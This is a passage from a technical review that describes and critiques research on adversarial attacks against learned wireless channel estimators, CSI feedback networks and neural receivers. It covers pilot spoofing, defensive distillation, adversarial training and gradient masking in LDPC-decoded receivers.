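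*Design and performance analysis of channel estimators under pilot spoofing attacks* (Darsena, Gelli and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result for many antennas and several paths. The least-squares error is the sum of a term proportional to the PSR and a term inversely proportional to the SNR. As the noise vanishes, the error approaches a floor that depends on the PSR and the angles from which the legitimate and spoofing signals arrive.

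An MMSE estimator can do much better if it uses the covariance of the received signal, including the attacker's contribution. When the base station has enough antennas and all the arrival angles differ, the estimator's error goes to zero as the noise does. Darsena and colleagues simulated a base station with 10 antennas that received equal power from the user and the eavesdropper, over three paths each. At high SNR, the MMSE estimator was almost as accurate as without spoofing.

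That result assumes the exact covariance. To estimate it, the base station has to average over many separate channel states while the attacker keeps sending the same pilot. The direct method needs a very large number of states, and a method that first separates the signal directions from the noise needs about a tenth as many. Darsena and colleagues also tried an LMMSE filter built from imperfect estimates of the attacker's angles and power, and its error grew as the SNR rose. This is probably because the noise variance acts as a penalty in the LMMSE formula, so with less noise the filter cancels the expected attacker more aggressively and an error in the assumed angles does more damage.

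They did not test an LMMSE filter built only on benign statistics, which is what a receiver unaware of the attack would have. Such a filter applies a fixed matrix $\mathbf{K}$, so it discards a spoofed pilot to the extent that the attacker's channel lies outside the directions the legitimate channel usually occupies. If the attacker's echoes fall in the same range of delays and angles, most of the false signal passes through, as the fixed perturbation does in the worked example. Zhai and colleagues rely on this in their attack on CSI feedback, where the phone's LMMSE estimator has a prior fixed before the attack.

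Designed interference also harms classical estimators more than careless interference does. *Security Vulnerability of FDD Massive MIMO Systems in Downlink Training Phase* (2018) optimises a jamming signal against downlink pilots and compares it with simpler jamming. On strongly correlated channels, well-designed pilots keep the estimation error very small with no jammer or a single-shot jammer, but the paper concludes that estimation is severely vulnerable to the optimised signal.

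### Fabricated signals over the air

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Undermining Deep Learning Based Channel Estimation via Adversarial Wireless Signal Fabrication* that attacks computed for the current input are impractical against channel estimation, because the attacker has no time to compute them and can't align a signal precisely with the pilots. Like Bahramali and colleagues, they train a generator to produce varying universal perturbations that resemble Gaussian noise. They train it to maximise the change in the network's output under a power limit.

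Before transmitting, the attacker uses the receiver's acknowledgement packets to estimate its own channel to the receiver as one complex number, then divides the perturbation by that number. At a fixed power, inverting a channel described by one number gives the same waveform as matching it, so the weakness of inversion that Kim and colleagues found does not arise. The single number leaves out differences across frequency. Hou and colleagues say that timing within 0.1 microseconds is enough for a 10 MHz system. An error of that size rotates the phase by a full circle from one edge of the band to the other, so the perturbation must still work under that rotation.

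They tested the attack over the air with software-defined radios at 2.4 GHz, in a network with two antennas at each end and a static environment. The targets were three kinds of learned estimator:

- a network that removes noise inside an iterative algorithm for sparse signals
- an untrained network that fits itself to each received signal
- a recurrent network that uses the correlation between successive signals

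Each estimator ran 1,000 times with and without the attack. The distance between pairs of estimates should be small because the channel hardly changes. Without the attack, 80% of the distances were below 0.01, but with it, the distances for all three estimators were above 0.5.

This is evidence that a transmitted signal can disturb learned estimators, but it gives little indication of how sensitive they are. The paper does not report the attack power, and it tests neither random noise of equal power nor a classical estimator. Least-squares estimates would also vary if the perturbation varied. If the channel and the pilots have amplitude 1, a random disturbance 9 dB below the pilots separates two least-squares estimates by about 0.5. The measure also misses some harm, since a fixed perturbation could make every estimate wrong by the same amount and leave the distances near zero.

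The lack of a noise test matters more because the attacker shapes the perturbation to look like noise. Hou and colleagues report that a receiver checking the statistics of its signal detected the attack at most 8% of the time. They give no false-alarm rate and did not test a detector or estimator designed against the attack.

### Bit errors in a learned detector

In *Multiuser Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning for OFDM Detection*, Ye, Chen and Liu measured the attack's effect on the decoded bits. The model they attacked takes 64 pilots and 64 data symbols together and outputs the data bits, so it estimates the channel only implicitly. They passed the attacker's signal through its own simulated fading channel and compared the attack with interference from an ordinary user at equal received power. The SNR was 15 dB throughout.

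At a PSR of −25 dB, ordinary interference no longer had a visible effect, but the strongest white-box attack, which looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities, still did. Ye and colleagues report a bit error rate of 0.06 under attack at −50 dB. They give the rate without an attack as 0.148, but also describe 0.06 as 300% higher than that rate, which implies 0.015. Starting the attack at a random point in the frame made almost no difference, and four attackers with the same total received power did more harm than one.

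The result at −50 dB can't be right for a real transmitter. The attack there is 35 dB weaker than the noise. For any detector, if a bit is wrong with probability $p$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension, a perturbation $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ chosen without knowledge of the noise can raise the probability to at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

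where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Over a frame of 128 symbols with energy 1 each, the perturbation has length 0.036 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.126, a ratio of 0.28. A bit error rate of 0.015 can then rise to about 0.03, half of the reported value. Either the attack used the receiver's actual noise, or the stated ratio does not describe the signals that reached the network.

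The limit does not rule out the results at higher power. At −25 dB the ratio is about 5, and a well-aimed perturbation could in principle cause nearly any error. The comparison with ordinary interference at that power is good evidence that how the attacker designs the perturbation matters. Ye and colleagues did not test a classical detector or a defence.

### Five standard attacks on a convolutional estimator

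*Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation* (Catak, Kuzlu et al., 2022) applies standard image attacks, with few changes, to a learned channel estimator. Its 256 examples come from MATLAB's 5G Toolbox, with one antenna at each end, five standard channel profiles and SNRs between 0 and 10 dB. The estimator has three convolutional layers and 6,977 weights, and outputs a grid of 612 subcarriers by 14 OFDM symbols.

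Four of the attacks follow the sign of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, while the basic iterative method (BIM), the momentum iterative method (MIM) and PGD take many. The fifth, named C&W after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small perturbation that achieves the attack's goal, with no fixed limit on the perturbation's size. The researchers added every perturbation directly to the network's input instead of sending it through a radio channel.

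The table gives the mean squared error for a selection of budgets $\epsilon$, before and after the defence described below. BIM and MIM gave results close to those of PGD.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0281 | 0.0279 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 0.0347 | 0.0279 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 3.0$ | 0.2345 | 0.0301 |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 0.0368 | 0.0292 |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 1.0$ | 0.0730 | 0.0292 |
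| PGD, $\epsilon = 3.0$ | 0.3170 | 0.0292 |
| C&W | 0.0298 | 0.0274 |

Catak and colleagues summarise these results with an "attack success ratio" of 0.9 for the iterative attacks at the largest budget. They describe it as the share of samples that an attack makes the network mispredict, but their formula divides the increase in error by the error under attack. A ratio of 0.9 therefore means that the error grew about tenfold, not that 90% of the estimates failed.

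How serious this is depends on what $\epsilon$ means. The attack formulas add $\pm\epsilon$ to each input value. The sample values listed in the paper have an average energy of about 0.44, so on this reading a budget of 0.1 is a PSR of about −16 dB, and budgets of 1.0 and 3.0 are 4 and 13 dB above the signal. The largest perturbation has energy 9 per value but adds only about 0.3 to the error, so the network suppresses most of it, whereas least squares would pass all of it into the estimate.

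The paper also allows other measures of the perturbation's size and doesn't specify which one the experiments used. If $\epsilon$ limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, a budget of 3.0 is a PSR of about −26 dB, and the network multiplies that length by about 16. The same table would then show a serious weakness. Testing random noise or a classical estimator under the same budget would have settled whether it does, but the paper includes neither test.

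The low figure for C&W does not show that the estimator resists that attack. On a classifier, C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer. An estimator has no equivalent threshold for success, and the paper does not report the size of the C&W perturbations.

### What defensive distillation changed

Distillation trains a teacher network, then trains a student network to reproduce the teacher's outputs. In this study, the teacher has 23,533 weights and the student has 6,977, the same number as the undefended network. The student's benign error was no worse than the undefended network's, and the success ratio of the iterative attacks fell from 0.9 to 0.07.

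Carlini and Wagner had already broken this defence for image classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). Distillation pushes a classifier's output probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that they barely respond to small input changes. The gradient of the usual loss almost vanishes, so attacks that follow it fail even though harmful perturbations still exist. Carlini and Wagner computed gradients from the values the network produces just before it converts them to probabilities, and fooled distilled networks about as reliably as ordinary ones.

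Catak and colleagues write that distillation reduces gradients to zero, so the standard attack objective no longer works. The effect they describe is gradient masking, in which a defence makes adversarial inputs harder to find but leaves the weakness in place. It is also unclear why distillation would have this effect here, because the estimator's listed layers are three convolutions that output channel values, with no final step that produces probabilities.

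PGD appears to have failed to find the most damaging perturbations for the distilled network. It produces the same error, 0.0292, at every budget from 0.5 to 3.0, although a larger budget should allow a larger error. At 3.0, single-step FGSM produces a higher error than multi-step PGD, 0.0301. PGD can use any perturbation that FGSM can, so it missed at least one that was more damaging than the one it found.

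If $\epsilon$ applies to each value, the reported error is far too low. All the sample values in the paper lie between −1 and 1, so a budget of 2.0 is enough to turn the received pilots of one channel into those of any other. An accurate estimator must then return the other channel. If the channel values are about as strong as the listed samples, the average error is about 0.44 + 0.44 = 0.88, thirty times the reported value. No training method can avoid this, because the changed pilots are exactly what the receiver would get from the other channel.

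The lower success ratio therefore shows only that these attacks, with these settings, no longer find harmful perturbations by following the distilled network's gradients. Such perturbations may still be common. An obvious next test is to compute perturbations on the undefended network, which has the same size and task, and add them to the distilled network's input. The paper does not report this or any other attack adapted to the defence.

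### A channel estimator in the attacker's hands

Attackers can also use learned estimators. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation Method Based on Frequency Domain Transformation and Channel Awareness*, built an estimator called SDRNet from networks for sharpening and denoising images. They used its channel estimates to attack modulation classifiers and did not attack SDRNet itself.

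The attack transforms a signal to the frequency domain, adds Gaussian noise, multiplies each component by a random number and transforms the result back. It averages the classifier's gradient over many such versions, so that the perturbation follows directions that affect the classifier consistently. It then multiplies the result by the complex conjugate of the attacker's channel, as Kim and colleagues' matched attack does.

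On one classifier, giving the attacker the channel estimate raised the misclassification rate from 68.7% to 79.9%, an increase of 11 percentage points (the paper reports the relative increase, 16.3%). On a second classifier, the rate was 77.5% with an MMSE channel estimate and 80.5% with SDRNet's. The better estimator raised the rate by three percentage points, much less than having a channel estimate at all did on the first classifier.

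Gao and colleagues passed the perturbations through a simulated channel, but they compared only attacks, without testing random noise of equal power or a defence. Their comparison with the matched attack is also hard to interpret, because they write that the classifier is more accurate under their attack, which would make theirs the weaker attack, but conclude that it is better.

### "Robust" estimators in 2026

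Recent papers on learned estimators often use "robust" to mean something other than resistance to an attacker. *Achieving Robust Channel Estimation Neural Networks on Doppler effects* (2026) proposes designing the training data to handle channels that change because the transmitter or receiver moves. *Phase-Aware CNN for Real-Time 5G/6G Channel Estimation with Hardware-in-the-loop Validation* (2026) measures robustness as the error over a range of SNRs. Its convolutional estimator had a lower error than both least squares and an LMMSE filter with ideal statistics at every SNR, with the largest gains at low and moderate SNR. The paper also tests networks trained for one type of area, such as rural or dense urban, in another.

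Most work that assumes a hostile transmitter is about jamming. *Brownian Bridge Diffusion-Assisted Joint Channel Estimation and Data Detection* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates its output by removing noise in steps, in a receiver meant to withstand jamming. Mendonça, Diniz and colleagues (2024) train an estimator to withstand jammed pilots in *Adversarial Training for Jamming-Robust Channel Estimation in OFDM Systems*. *A Novel LSTM-based OFDM Channel Estimation for Adversarial Attack Defending* changes the training loss of a recurrent estimator for the same purpose.

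## Attacks on learned channel-state feedback

Without compression, a phone reporting the downlink channel to a base station with 32 antennas and 1,024 subcarriers would have to send 32,768 complex numbers.

*Deep Learning for Massive MIMO CSI Feedback* (Wen, Shih and Jin, 2017) introduced CsiNet, the learned scheme that most later work builds on. A Fourier transform first turns the grid of antennas and subcarriers into a grid of directions and echo delays. Echoes arrive within a limited time, so the phone can keep only the first 32 delays, which leaves 1,024 complex numbers. The encoder compresses these into a short list of numbers, the codeword, and the decoder rebuilds the channel from it. On simulated indoor channels, the NMSE was −17.4 dB when the codeword was a quarter of the original length and −6.2 dB when it was one thirty-second.

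Wen and colleagues assumed that the phone had a perfect estimate of the channel and that the codeword arrived intact. Later attacks each exploit one of these assumptions.

### Perturbing the codeword in transit

In analogue feedback the phone transmits the numbers in the codeword directly as signal amplitudes, without converting them to bits. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, attacked CsiNet in this form. Their attacker adds one constant perturbation $\mathbf{p}$ to every codeword $\mathbf{s}$, chosen to maximise

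$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_{\mathrm{dec}}(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{p})-\mathbf{H}\|^2,$$

where $f_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder and $\mathbf{H}$ the true channel. To find $\mathbf{p}$, they inserted a layer that only adds a constant between the trained encoder and decoder, froze both networks, and trained the constant to increase the error over 30,000 channels. White noise of the same power served as the control.

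The perturbation did far more damage than the noise. Retraining CsiNet with noise on the codeword protected it much better against noise than against the perturbation. At a PSR of −30 dB, the perturbation raised the NMSE by 8.9 dB for a network trained at an SNR of 10 dB, and by 14.0 dB for one trained at 20 dB.

The training noise at 20 dB has ten times the energy of this perturbation, but the noise is spread over the codeword's 512 numbers. The perturbation is about 7 times the noise's standard deviation along any one direction, so training almost never included a disturbance that large in the harmful direction. With training noise at 10 dB, the perturbation is only 2.3 times the standard deviation, which fits the smaller rise in error.

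Liu and colleagues also found that shorter codewords were slightly more robust, in that the error under attack stayed closer to the benign error. This is partly because shorter codewords have a higher benign error to begin with. CsiNet's benign error is 11 dB higher when the codeword is 1/32 of the original length than when it is 1/4.

The attack assumes that the attacker knows its channel to the base station and corrects for it, so that $\mathbf{p}$ arrives exactly as designed. Analogue feedback can be harder to attack than digital feedback. Zhang and colleagues needed up to 16 times more attack power against a learned analogue scheme than against a classical digital one.

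Digital feedback largely prevents this attack. The phone rounds the codeword to bits, protects them with an error-correcting code and adds a checksum. The code corrects the errors caused by a weak perturbation. A strong one makes the checksum fail, so the base station discards the report and can request another. Zhai and colleagues cite earlier work by several of the same researchers that found attacks on this link ineffective under the conditions tested. A dishonest phone can still falsify its own report, and *WHACK* (Meneghello, Restuccia and Rossi, 2024) describes an attack on other users' service that does this.

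### A correct report of the wrong channel

A checksum confirms that the base station received the bits the phone sent. It gives no information about whether the phone measured the right channel. Zhai and colleagues attack the pilots, before the phone has produced any bits to protect. In their simulation, the report passes through five steps:

1. The base station sends pilots from 32 antennas during one OFDM symbol of 1,024 subcarriers. Each antenna uses every 32nd subcarrier, so the pilots don't overlap. The channel follows CDL-C, a standard 3GPP model with clusters of echoes and no direct path.
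2. The phone computes an LMMSE estimate, using channel statistics fixed in advance. The pilot SNR is 10 dB.
3. An encoder with the Transformer architecture turns the estimate into 104 numbers between −½ and ½.
4. The phone rounds each number to one of four levels and sends two bits for each, 208 bits in all.
5. A decoder at the base station rebuilds the channel, and the base station aims its beam accordingly.

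Without an attack, the phone's channel estimate has an NMSE of −22.75 dB and the base station's reconstruction has an NMSE of −10.83 dB. The error energy is therefore 0.5% of the channel's energy at the phone and 8.3% at the base station, so compression causes nearly all of the error at the base station.

An attacker who transmits during the pilots shifts the phone's LMMSE estimate. The phone then encodes the wrong estimate, so the base station gets the wrong channel even if every later step works perfectly.

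The attacker in this study has 32 antennas and is synchronised with the base station. It has full knowledge of the networks, the LMMSE filter and the pilots, and it can train on separate examples of legitimate channels. It does not observe the current channel, the noise or the received pilots. It knows its own channel to the phone only through statistics, including the average strength, the spread of delays, and the direction and phase of the direct path.

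A generator network produces the attacker's waveform from random numbers and a learned template, then scales it to the energy budget. At each training step, the researchers drew new channels and noise and adjusted the generator to increase the error in the base station's final reconstruction. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they ignored it when computing gradients but included it when measuring the error. They compared the generator with a single fixed waveform optimised by PGD for the same goal, and with one optimised to move the phone's estimate as far as possible.

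The table gives the results at a PSR of −4 dB, averaged over three training runs. The direct path from attacker to phone carries ten times the energy of the echoes. The direction score is the squared cosine similarity between the true and reconstructed channels across the antennas. It equals the share of the achievable signal power that the beam delivers on an average subcarrier.

| Interference during pilots | NMSE at phone (dB) | NMSE at base station (dB) | Beamforming rate (bit/s/Hz) | Direction score |
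|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.75 | −10.83 | 3.290 | 0.921 |
| Gaussian | −16.30 | −10.31 | 3.277 | 0.911 |
| Copy of the pilots | −21.52 | −10.79 | 3.289 | 0.920 |
| Noise beamed at the phone | −2.73 | −4.45 | 2.988 | 0.728 |
| Fixed waveform, aimed at the estimate | 5.63 | −1.82 | 2.662 | 0.570 |
| Fixed waveform, aimed at the reconstruction | 2.89 | 0.62 | 2.421 | 0.480 |
| Generator, aimed at the reconstruction | 2.80 | 0.84 | 2.429 | 0.485 |

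The generator's attack raises the reconstruction NMSE to 0.84 dB, slightly worse than estimating the channel as zero, and reduces the rate by 26%. The beam still delivers about half of the achievable power. A beam in a random direction would deliver about 1/32, so the reconstruction keeps much of the channel's direction even though its error is large.

### How strong the attack is at the phone

The −4 dB is the ratio of transmitted energies, and the ratio at the phone is much higher. Each pilot tone comes from a single base-station antenna, but the attacker can send from all 32 antennas so that their signals add in phase along the known direct path. Under the paper's channel model, this multiplies the received power by about 29. The simulation gives the two links equal average gain, so noise beamed at the phone arrives almost 11 dB stronger than the pilots.

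The table supports this calculation. Gaussian interference gets no gain from the antennas and arrives with about 0.4 times the pilots' energy (−4 dB). It adds 0.018 to the phone's error, so the LMMSE filter lets through about 4.5% of it. Applying the same percentage to interference with 11.7 times the pilots' energy gives an error of 0.53, or −2.7 dB, which matches the table's row for beamed noise.

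Zhai and colleagues report that the generator's waveform and the beamed noise arrive with almost the same energy, about 0.1 dB apart, so the 5.3 dB difference in reconstruction NMSE between them is the effect of waveform design. Most of the 11 dB difference between the generator and Gaussian interference arises because the generator's signal is aimed at the phone and the Gaussian interference isn't. The result shows that a transmitter with a modest power budget can disrupt feedback if it has a large antenna array and a good path to the phone, but it is not evidence that a small disturbance at the phone's antenna can do so.

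### Estimation error and reconstruction error

The waveform that does the most damage to the phone's estimate does less damage to the base station's reconstruction than a waveform aimed at the reconstruction. The two fixed waveforms in the table had the same energy budget, information and number of training passes, and differed only in what they maximised. The one aimed at the estimate produced an NMSE of 5.63 dB at the phone and −1.82 dB at the base station, while the one aimed at the reconstruction produced 2.89 dB and 0.62 dB.

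This happens because the encoder and decoder have sensitive directions of their own. Suppose the phone's filter doubles a disturbance along direction A and leaves one along direction B unchanged. Suppose also that the feedback networks pass on a tenth of the amplitude of an error along A and all of an error along B. A disturbance of energy 1 along A then causes a squared estimation error of 4 and a squared reconstruction error of 0.04, while the same energy along B causes a squared error of 1 in both places. An attacker who considers only the error in the phone's estimate would choose A.

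The networks probably suppress many errors because 208 bits can describe only channels similar to the training examples. For all four strong attacks in the table, the error was smaller after feedback than before it, so reporting the corrupted estimate uncompressed would have given the base station a larger squared error. The error energy fell from 3.7 to 0.66 times the channel's energy with the estimate-aimed waveform, and from 1.9 to 1.2 times with the generator's waveform.

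Most of the damage therefore arises in the classical LMMSE estimator, and the learned part reduces it by an amount that depends on the waveform. The paper does not establish that learned compression is more fragile than classical feedback, because it includes no classical scheme for comparison. Its results do show that testing the estimator alone can misidentify the most damaging attack. Testing with random noise is also uninformative here, because Gaussian interference more than quadrupled the phone's error but raised the reconstruction NMSE by only 0.5 dB.

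### With and without a direct path

Statistical knowledge helps the attacker only if part of its channel stays constant over time. Zhai and colleagues used the same ten channel draws to compare a generator trained on the channel's statistics with generators trained for the exact channel. The table gives the reconstruction NMSE in dB at a PSR of −4 dB.

| Attacker's channel to the phone | Statistics only | Exact channel |
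|---|---|---|
| Direct path 10 dB above echoes | 0.82 | 1.27 |
| Direct path 4 dB above echoes | −0.25 | 1.35 |
| Echoes only | −8.59 | 1.27 |

When signals reach the phone only as echoes, those from the 32 antennas arrive with random relative phases. In the paper's model, any waveform designed in advance arrives with an average of 0.4 times the pilots' energy, however the attacker distributes it over the antennas. An attacker who knows the exact channel can align the phases on every subcarrier and deliver up to 32 times as much energy (15 dB more). The beamforming rate under attack is 3.223 bit/s/Hz when the attacker knows only the channel statistics and 2.320 bit/s/Hz when the attacker knows the exact channel.

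Exact knowledge of the channel is particularly hard to get in systems that need feedback. The phone transmits on the uplink frequency, but the attack has to arrive on the downlink frequency, so listening to the phone does not reveal the channel the attacker needs. For an attacker with no direct path, −8.59 dB is therefore the more realistic figure.

The researchers also trained a generator on channels with a direct path 2 dB above the echoes, at a PSR of −2 dB, and tested it on channels with other direct-path strengths. When the direct path was 10 dB above the echoes, the generator caused an NMSE of 2.04 dB, against 2.83 dB for a generator trained for that channel. At 4 dB, the figures were 1.33 and 1.64 dB.

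This test did not change the direction or phase of the direct path. A receiver 3.6 degrees off the centre of the beam from a 32-antenna array with half-wavelength spacing gets almost none of its power. A phone 100 m away can therefore leave the beam by moving 6 m sideways, unless the attacker tracks it or spreads its energy over more directions. The phase reverses when the phone moves 7.5 cm along the path, half a wavelength at 2 GHz. This reversal does not affect the size of the estimation error, because the LMMSE filter is linear, but the networks may respond differently to the rotated error.

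### Training the feedback networks against the attacker

Zhai and colleagues defend the system with alternating adversarial training, a form of adversarial training in which the attacker is a generator that keeps learning. It leaves the phone's LMMSE estimator as it was and retrains only the encoder and decoder. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the two feedback networks and $\phi$ for those of the generator, the objective is

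$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \lambda\,R_{\mathrm{benign}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta,\phi).$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{benign}}$ is the average reconstruction error on clean pilots, $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the average error on attacked pilots, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $R_{\mathrm{benign}}$, normally 0.5. Training starts from networks already trained on clean pilots. For each batch of channels, the generator takes two steps that increase $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$, and then the feedback networks take one step that reduces the weighted sum of the two errors. Both errors measure the distance from the true channel, so the networks learn to undo the contamination where they can.

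The researchers evaluated the defended networks by freezing them and training a new attack generator against them. The table compares the ordinary and defended systems, each attacked by a generator trained against it.

| Attacker's channel | PSR (dB) | NMSE, ordinary (dB) | NMSE, defended (dB) | Gain (dB) | Rate, ordinary | Rate, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path at 10 dB | −4 | 0.84 | −2.31 | 3.15 | 2.429 | 2.586 |
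| Direct path at 10 dB | 0 | 4.64 | 1.36 | 3.28 | 1.684 | 2.251 |
| Direct path at 4 dB | −4 | −0.20 | −2.72 | 2.53 | 2.527 | 2.555 |
| Direct path at 4 dB | 0 | 3.85 | 0.06 | 3.79 | 1.822 | 2.294 |
| Echoes only | −4 | −8.39 | −10.81 | 2.40 | 3.217 | 3.293 |
| Echoes only | 0 | −6.52 | −9.17 | 2.65 | 3.144 | 3.244 |

The defence gains 2.40 to 3.79 dB, but this only partly offsets the attack. In the first row, it recovers 18% of the beamforming rate lost to the attack. The results at 0 dB with a direct path are less certain, because the ordinary system's error varied widely across the three training runs.

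In the first row's setting, the generator trained against the ordinary system caused an NMSE of −3.55 dB on the defended one. Reusing it instead of training a new generator against the defended system would have overstated the defence's gain by 1.2 dB. A fixed waveform optimised by PGD against the defended networks was slightly more damaging than the new generator, with an NMSE of −2.06 dB.

In a second experiment, the feedback network received the same amount of training under every method, again with the strong direct path at −4 dB. The NMSE under a newly trained generator was 2.46 dB after further ordinary training, 2.32 dB after training with Gaussian interference, 1.15 dB after training against a fixed generator, and −2.25 dB after alternating training. Gaussian interference helped little, probably because the phone's LMMSE filter removes about 95% of it before the encoder receives the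 estimate. Jittering works much better in the subspace model described earlier, where the estimator itself is trained on the noisy input.

Further ordinary training improved the benign NMSE from −10.83 to −12.28 dB but worsened the NMSE under a newly trained attack from 0.84 to 2.46 dB.

### The price in ordinary operation

How much the defence reduces benign accuracy depends on the attacker's channel and on $\lambda$. With the strong direct path at −4 dB, the benign NMSE was −12.28 dB for the ordinary networks, −10.29 dB for the defended ones with $\lambda = 0.5$ and −7.33 dB with $\lambda = 0$. The recommended setting, $\lambda = 0.5$, therefore worsens benign NMSE by about 2 dB. Dropping the benign term ($\lambda = 0$) worsens it by about another 3 dB and doesn't help under attack, where the NMSE was −2.11 dB, slightly worse than with $\lambda = 0.5$.

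At a PSR of 0 dB, the two settings differ in what they protect:

| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| NMSE under attack (dB) | −0.72 | 1.31 |
| Direction score under attack | 0.301 | 0.425 |
| Beamforming rate under attack (bit/s/Hz) | 1.871 | 2.266 |
| Benign NMSE (dB) | −5.89 | −12.70 |

Training on attacked pilots alone gives a lower squared error but a worse beam than training with $\lambda = 0.5$. A network can reduce its squared error by shrinking an uncertain reconstruction towards zero, but this does not improve the reconstruction's direction, which is all that matters for the beam. Choosing between the two settings by NMSE under attack would therefore select the one with the lower rate. Training with $\lambda = 0.5$ also degrades benign NMSE less here, by 0.45 dB from the ordinary networks' −13.15 dB.

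With echoes only, the defence barely changed the benign NMSE. At −4 dB it was −13.17 dB for the ordinary networks and −13.18 dB for the defended ones, and at 0 dB the defended networks were 0.1 dB worse.

The comparison gives beamforming rates only under attack, so it is not known exactly how much the defence lowers throughput when there is no attack. The loss is probably small, because Gaussian interference in the main experiment raised the NMSE by 0.5 dB but lowered the rate by only 0.013 bit/s/Hz.

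Each defended system was tested against the same attacker channel and power it was trained on. The paper does not test defended systems under other conditions, although a deployed system could not predict an attacker's position or power. It also does not test whether a phone could estimate and subtract the disturbance, which may be feasible when a fixed waveform arrives over a steady direct path.

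The method also requires the encoder and decoder to be trained together. Ngo and colleagues note that validation across vendors is already harder for systems split between phone and network. If one company supplies the encoder and another the decoder, they would have to share a simulated attacker as well as training data, or find a way to make each half robust separately.

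## Neural receivers and how weak tests overstate robustness

A conventional decoder turns the LLRs from a neural receiver into data and corrects many of the receiver's errors. It also interferes with the standard search for harmful perturbations, so a careless test can make a fragile receiver look robust.

### The receiver and its decoder

*A Neural Receiver for 5G NR Multi-user MIMO* (Cammerer, Aït Aoudia and colleagues, 2023) describes a receiver built with Nvidia's simulator Sionna. A small convolutional network combines a least-squares channel estimate at the pilots with the received grid and each cell's distance from the nearest pilot. Further blocks refine the result while exchanging information between users, and a last network outputs the LLRs. Training minimises cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, over all coded bits. The receiver came within 1 dB of LMMSE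 channel estimation followed by a strong conventional detector, with much less computation.

DeepRx takes similar inputs, and Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen (2020) attribute much of its gain to the data cells. A transmitted data symbol can take only a few values, so these cells also carry information about the channel, which the network can use where pilots are sparse.

In both designs the decoder is outside the neural network. The same is true of the receiver in *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a ... Neural Receiver* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026). They trained it on simulated channels for a corridor, then tested it over the air in that corridor. At a corner without line of sight, it delivered 16.2 Mb/s, compared with 4.1 Mb/s for a conventional receiver. They did not test any attacks.

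5G protects data with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. Each parity check requires a small group of coded bits to contain an even number of ones. The usual decoding method, belief propagation, works in rounds. For each bit in a group, the decoder computes what the other bits imply about it, adds this to the bit's own LLR, and repeats. If two other bits have LLRs $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$, the implied LLR is

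$$\ell_a \boxplus \ell_b = 2\tanh^{-1}\!\big(\tanh(\ell_a/2)\,\tanh(\ell_b/2)\big).$$

With $\ell_a = 10$ and $\ell_b = 2$, the result is 2.00, so it is only as certain as the less certain bit. Raising $\ell_b$ by 0.1 raises the result by 0.1, but raising $\ell_a$ by 0.1 raises it by only 0.00003. Most small changes to confident LLRs therefore barely affect the output.

### An attack no better than noise

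Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, attacked two neural receivers, each followed by a 5G LDPC decoder running ten iterations. The first was a version of Sionna's NeuralReceiver with 4.86 million weights, compared with about 730,000 in the receiver of Cammerer and colleagues. The second was a DeepRx reduced to 0.64 million weights.

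In their simulation, a phone sends blocks of 1,392 data bits over a standard 3GPP channel to a base station with two antennas. The grid has 14 OFDM symbols and 128 subcarriers, so the attacker can change 3,584 complex values across the two antennas. They define PSR at the receiver's antennas, relative to a signal of average power 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is 5 dB per data bit, and each QPSK symbol carries about one data bit, so the noise is roughly 5 dB below the signal.

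The standard attack maximises the cross-entropy between the true data bits and the decoder's output. Its gradient runs back through all ten decoder iterations and then through the network. Saini and colleagues ran PGD on this objective for 100 steps and compared it with one-step FGM and with Gaussian noise of the same energy. The three BLER curves were nearly identical, with no visible increase at a PSR of −8 dB or lower and a BLER close to 1 at 0 dB.

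This would mean that an attacker gains nothing by designing the perturbation. That would be possible only if the receiver responded about equally to every direction of its input, which is very unlikely for a function that suppresses noise. A perturbation at −10 dB is also nearly 50 times as long as the noise's standard deviation along any one direction, so a designed perturbation could easily do more harm than a random one.

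### Where the gradient went

To find the cause, Saini and colleagues measured the length of the gradient at zero perturbation, averaged over ten channels. For the end-to-end objective it was about $10^{-7}$ on the NeuralReceiver and $10^{-9}$ on DeepRx, but for an objective computed from the decoder's input LLRs it was about $10^{-3}$ on both.

They then computed the cross-entropy separately after each decoder iteration. On the NeuralReceiver, the gradient fell from about $10^{-3}$ after the first iteration to $10^{-7}$ after the fifth, where it matched the end-to-end value. On DeepRx, it was smallest after the fourth. PGD rescales every gradient to the same step length, so a small gradient alone would not stop the search. But these values are close to the limit of numerical precision, so after rescaling the search probably follows rounding errors.

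This is gradient masking, described earlier for defensive distillation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They trace masking to operations with no usable derivative, to randomness in the defence, and to long iterative computations in which gradients vanish or explode. LDPC decoding falls into the last category, although it is not designed as a defence.

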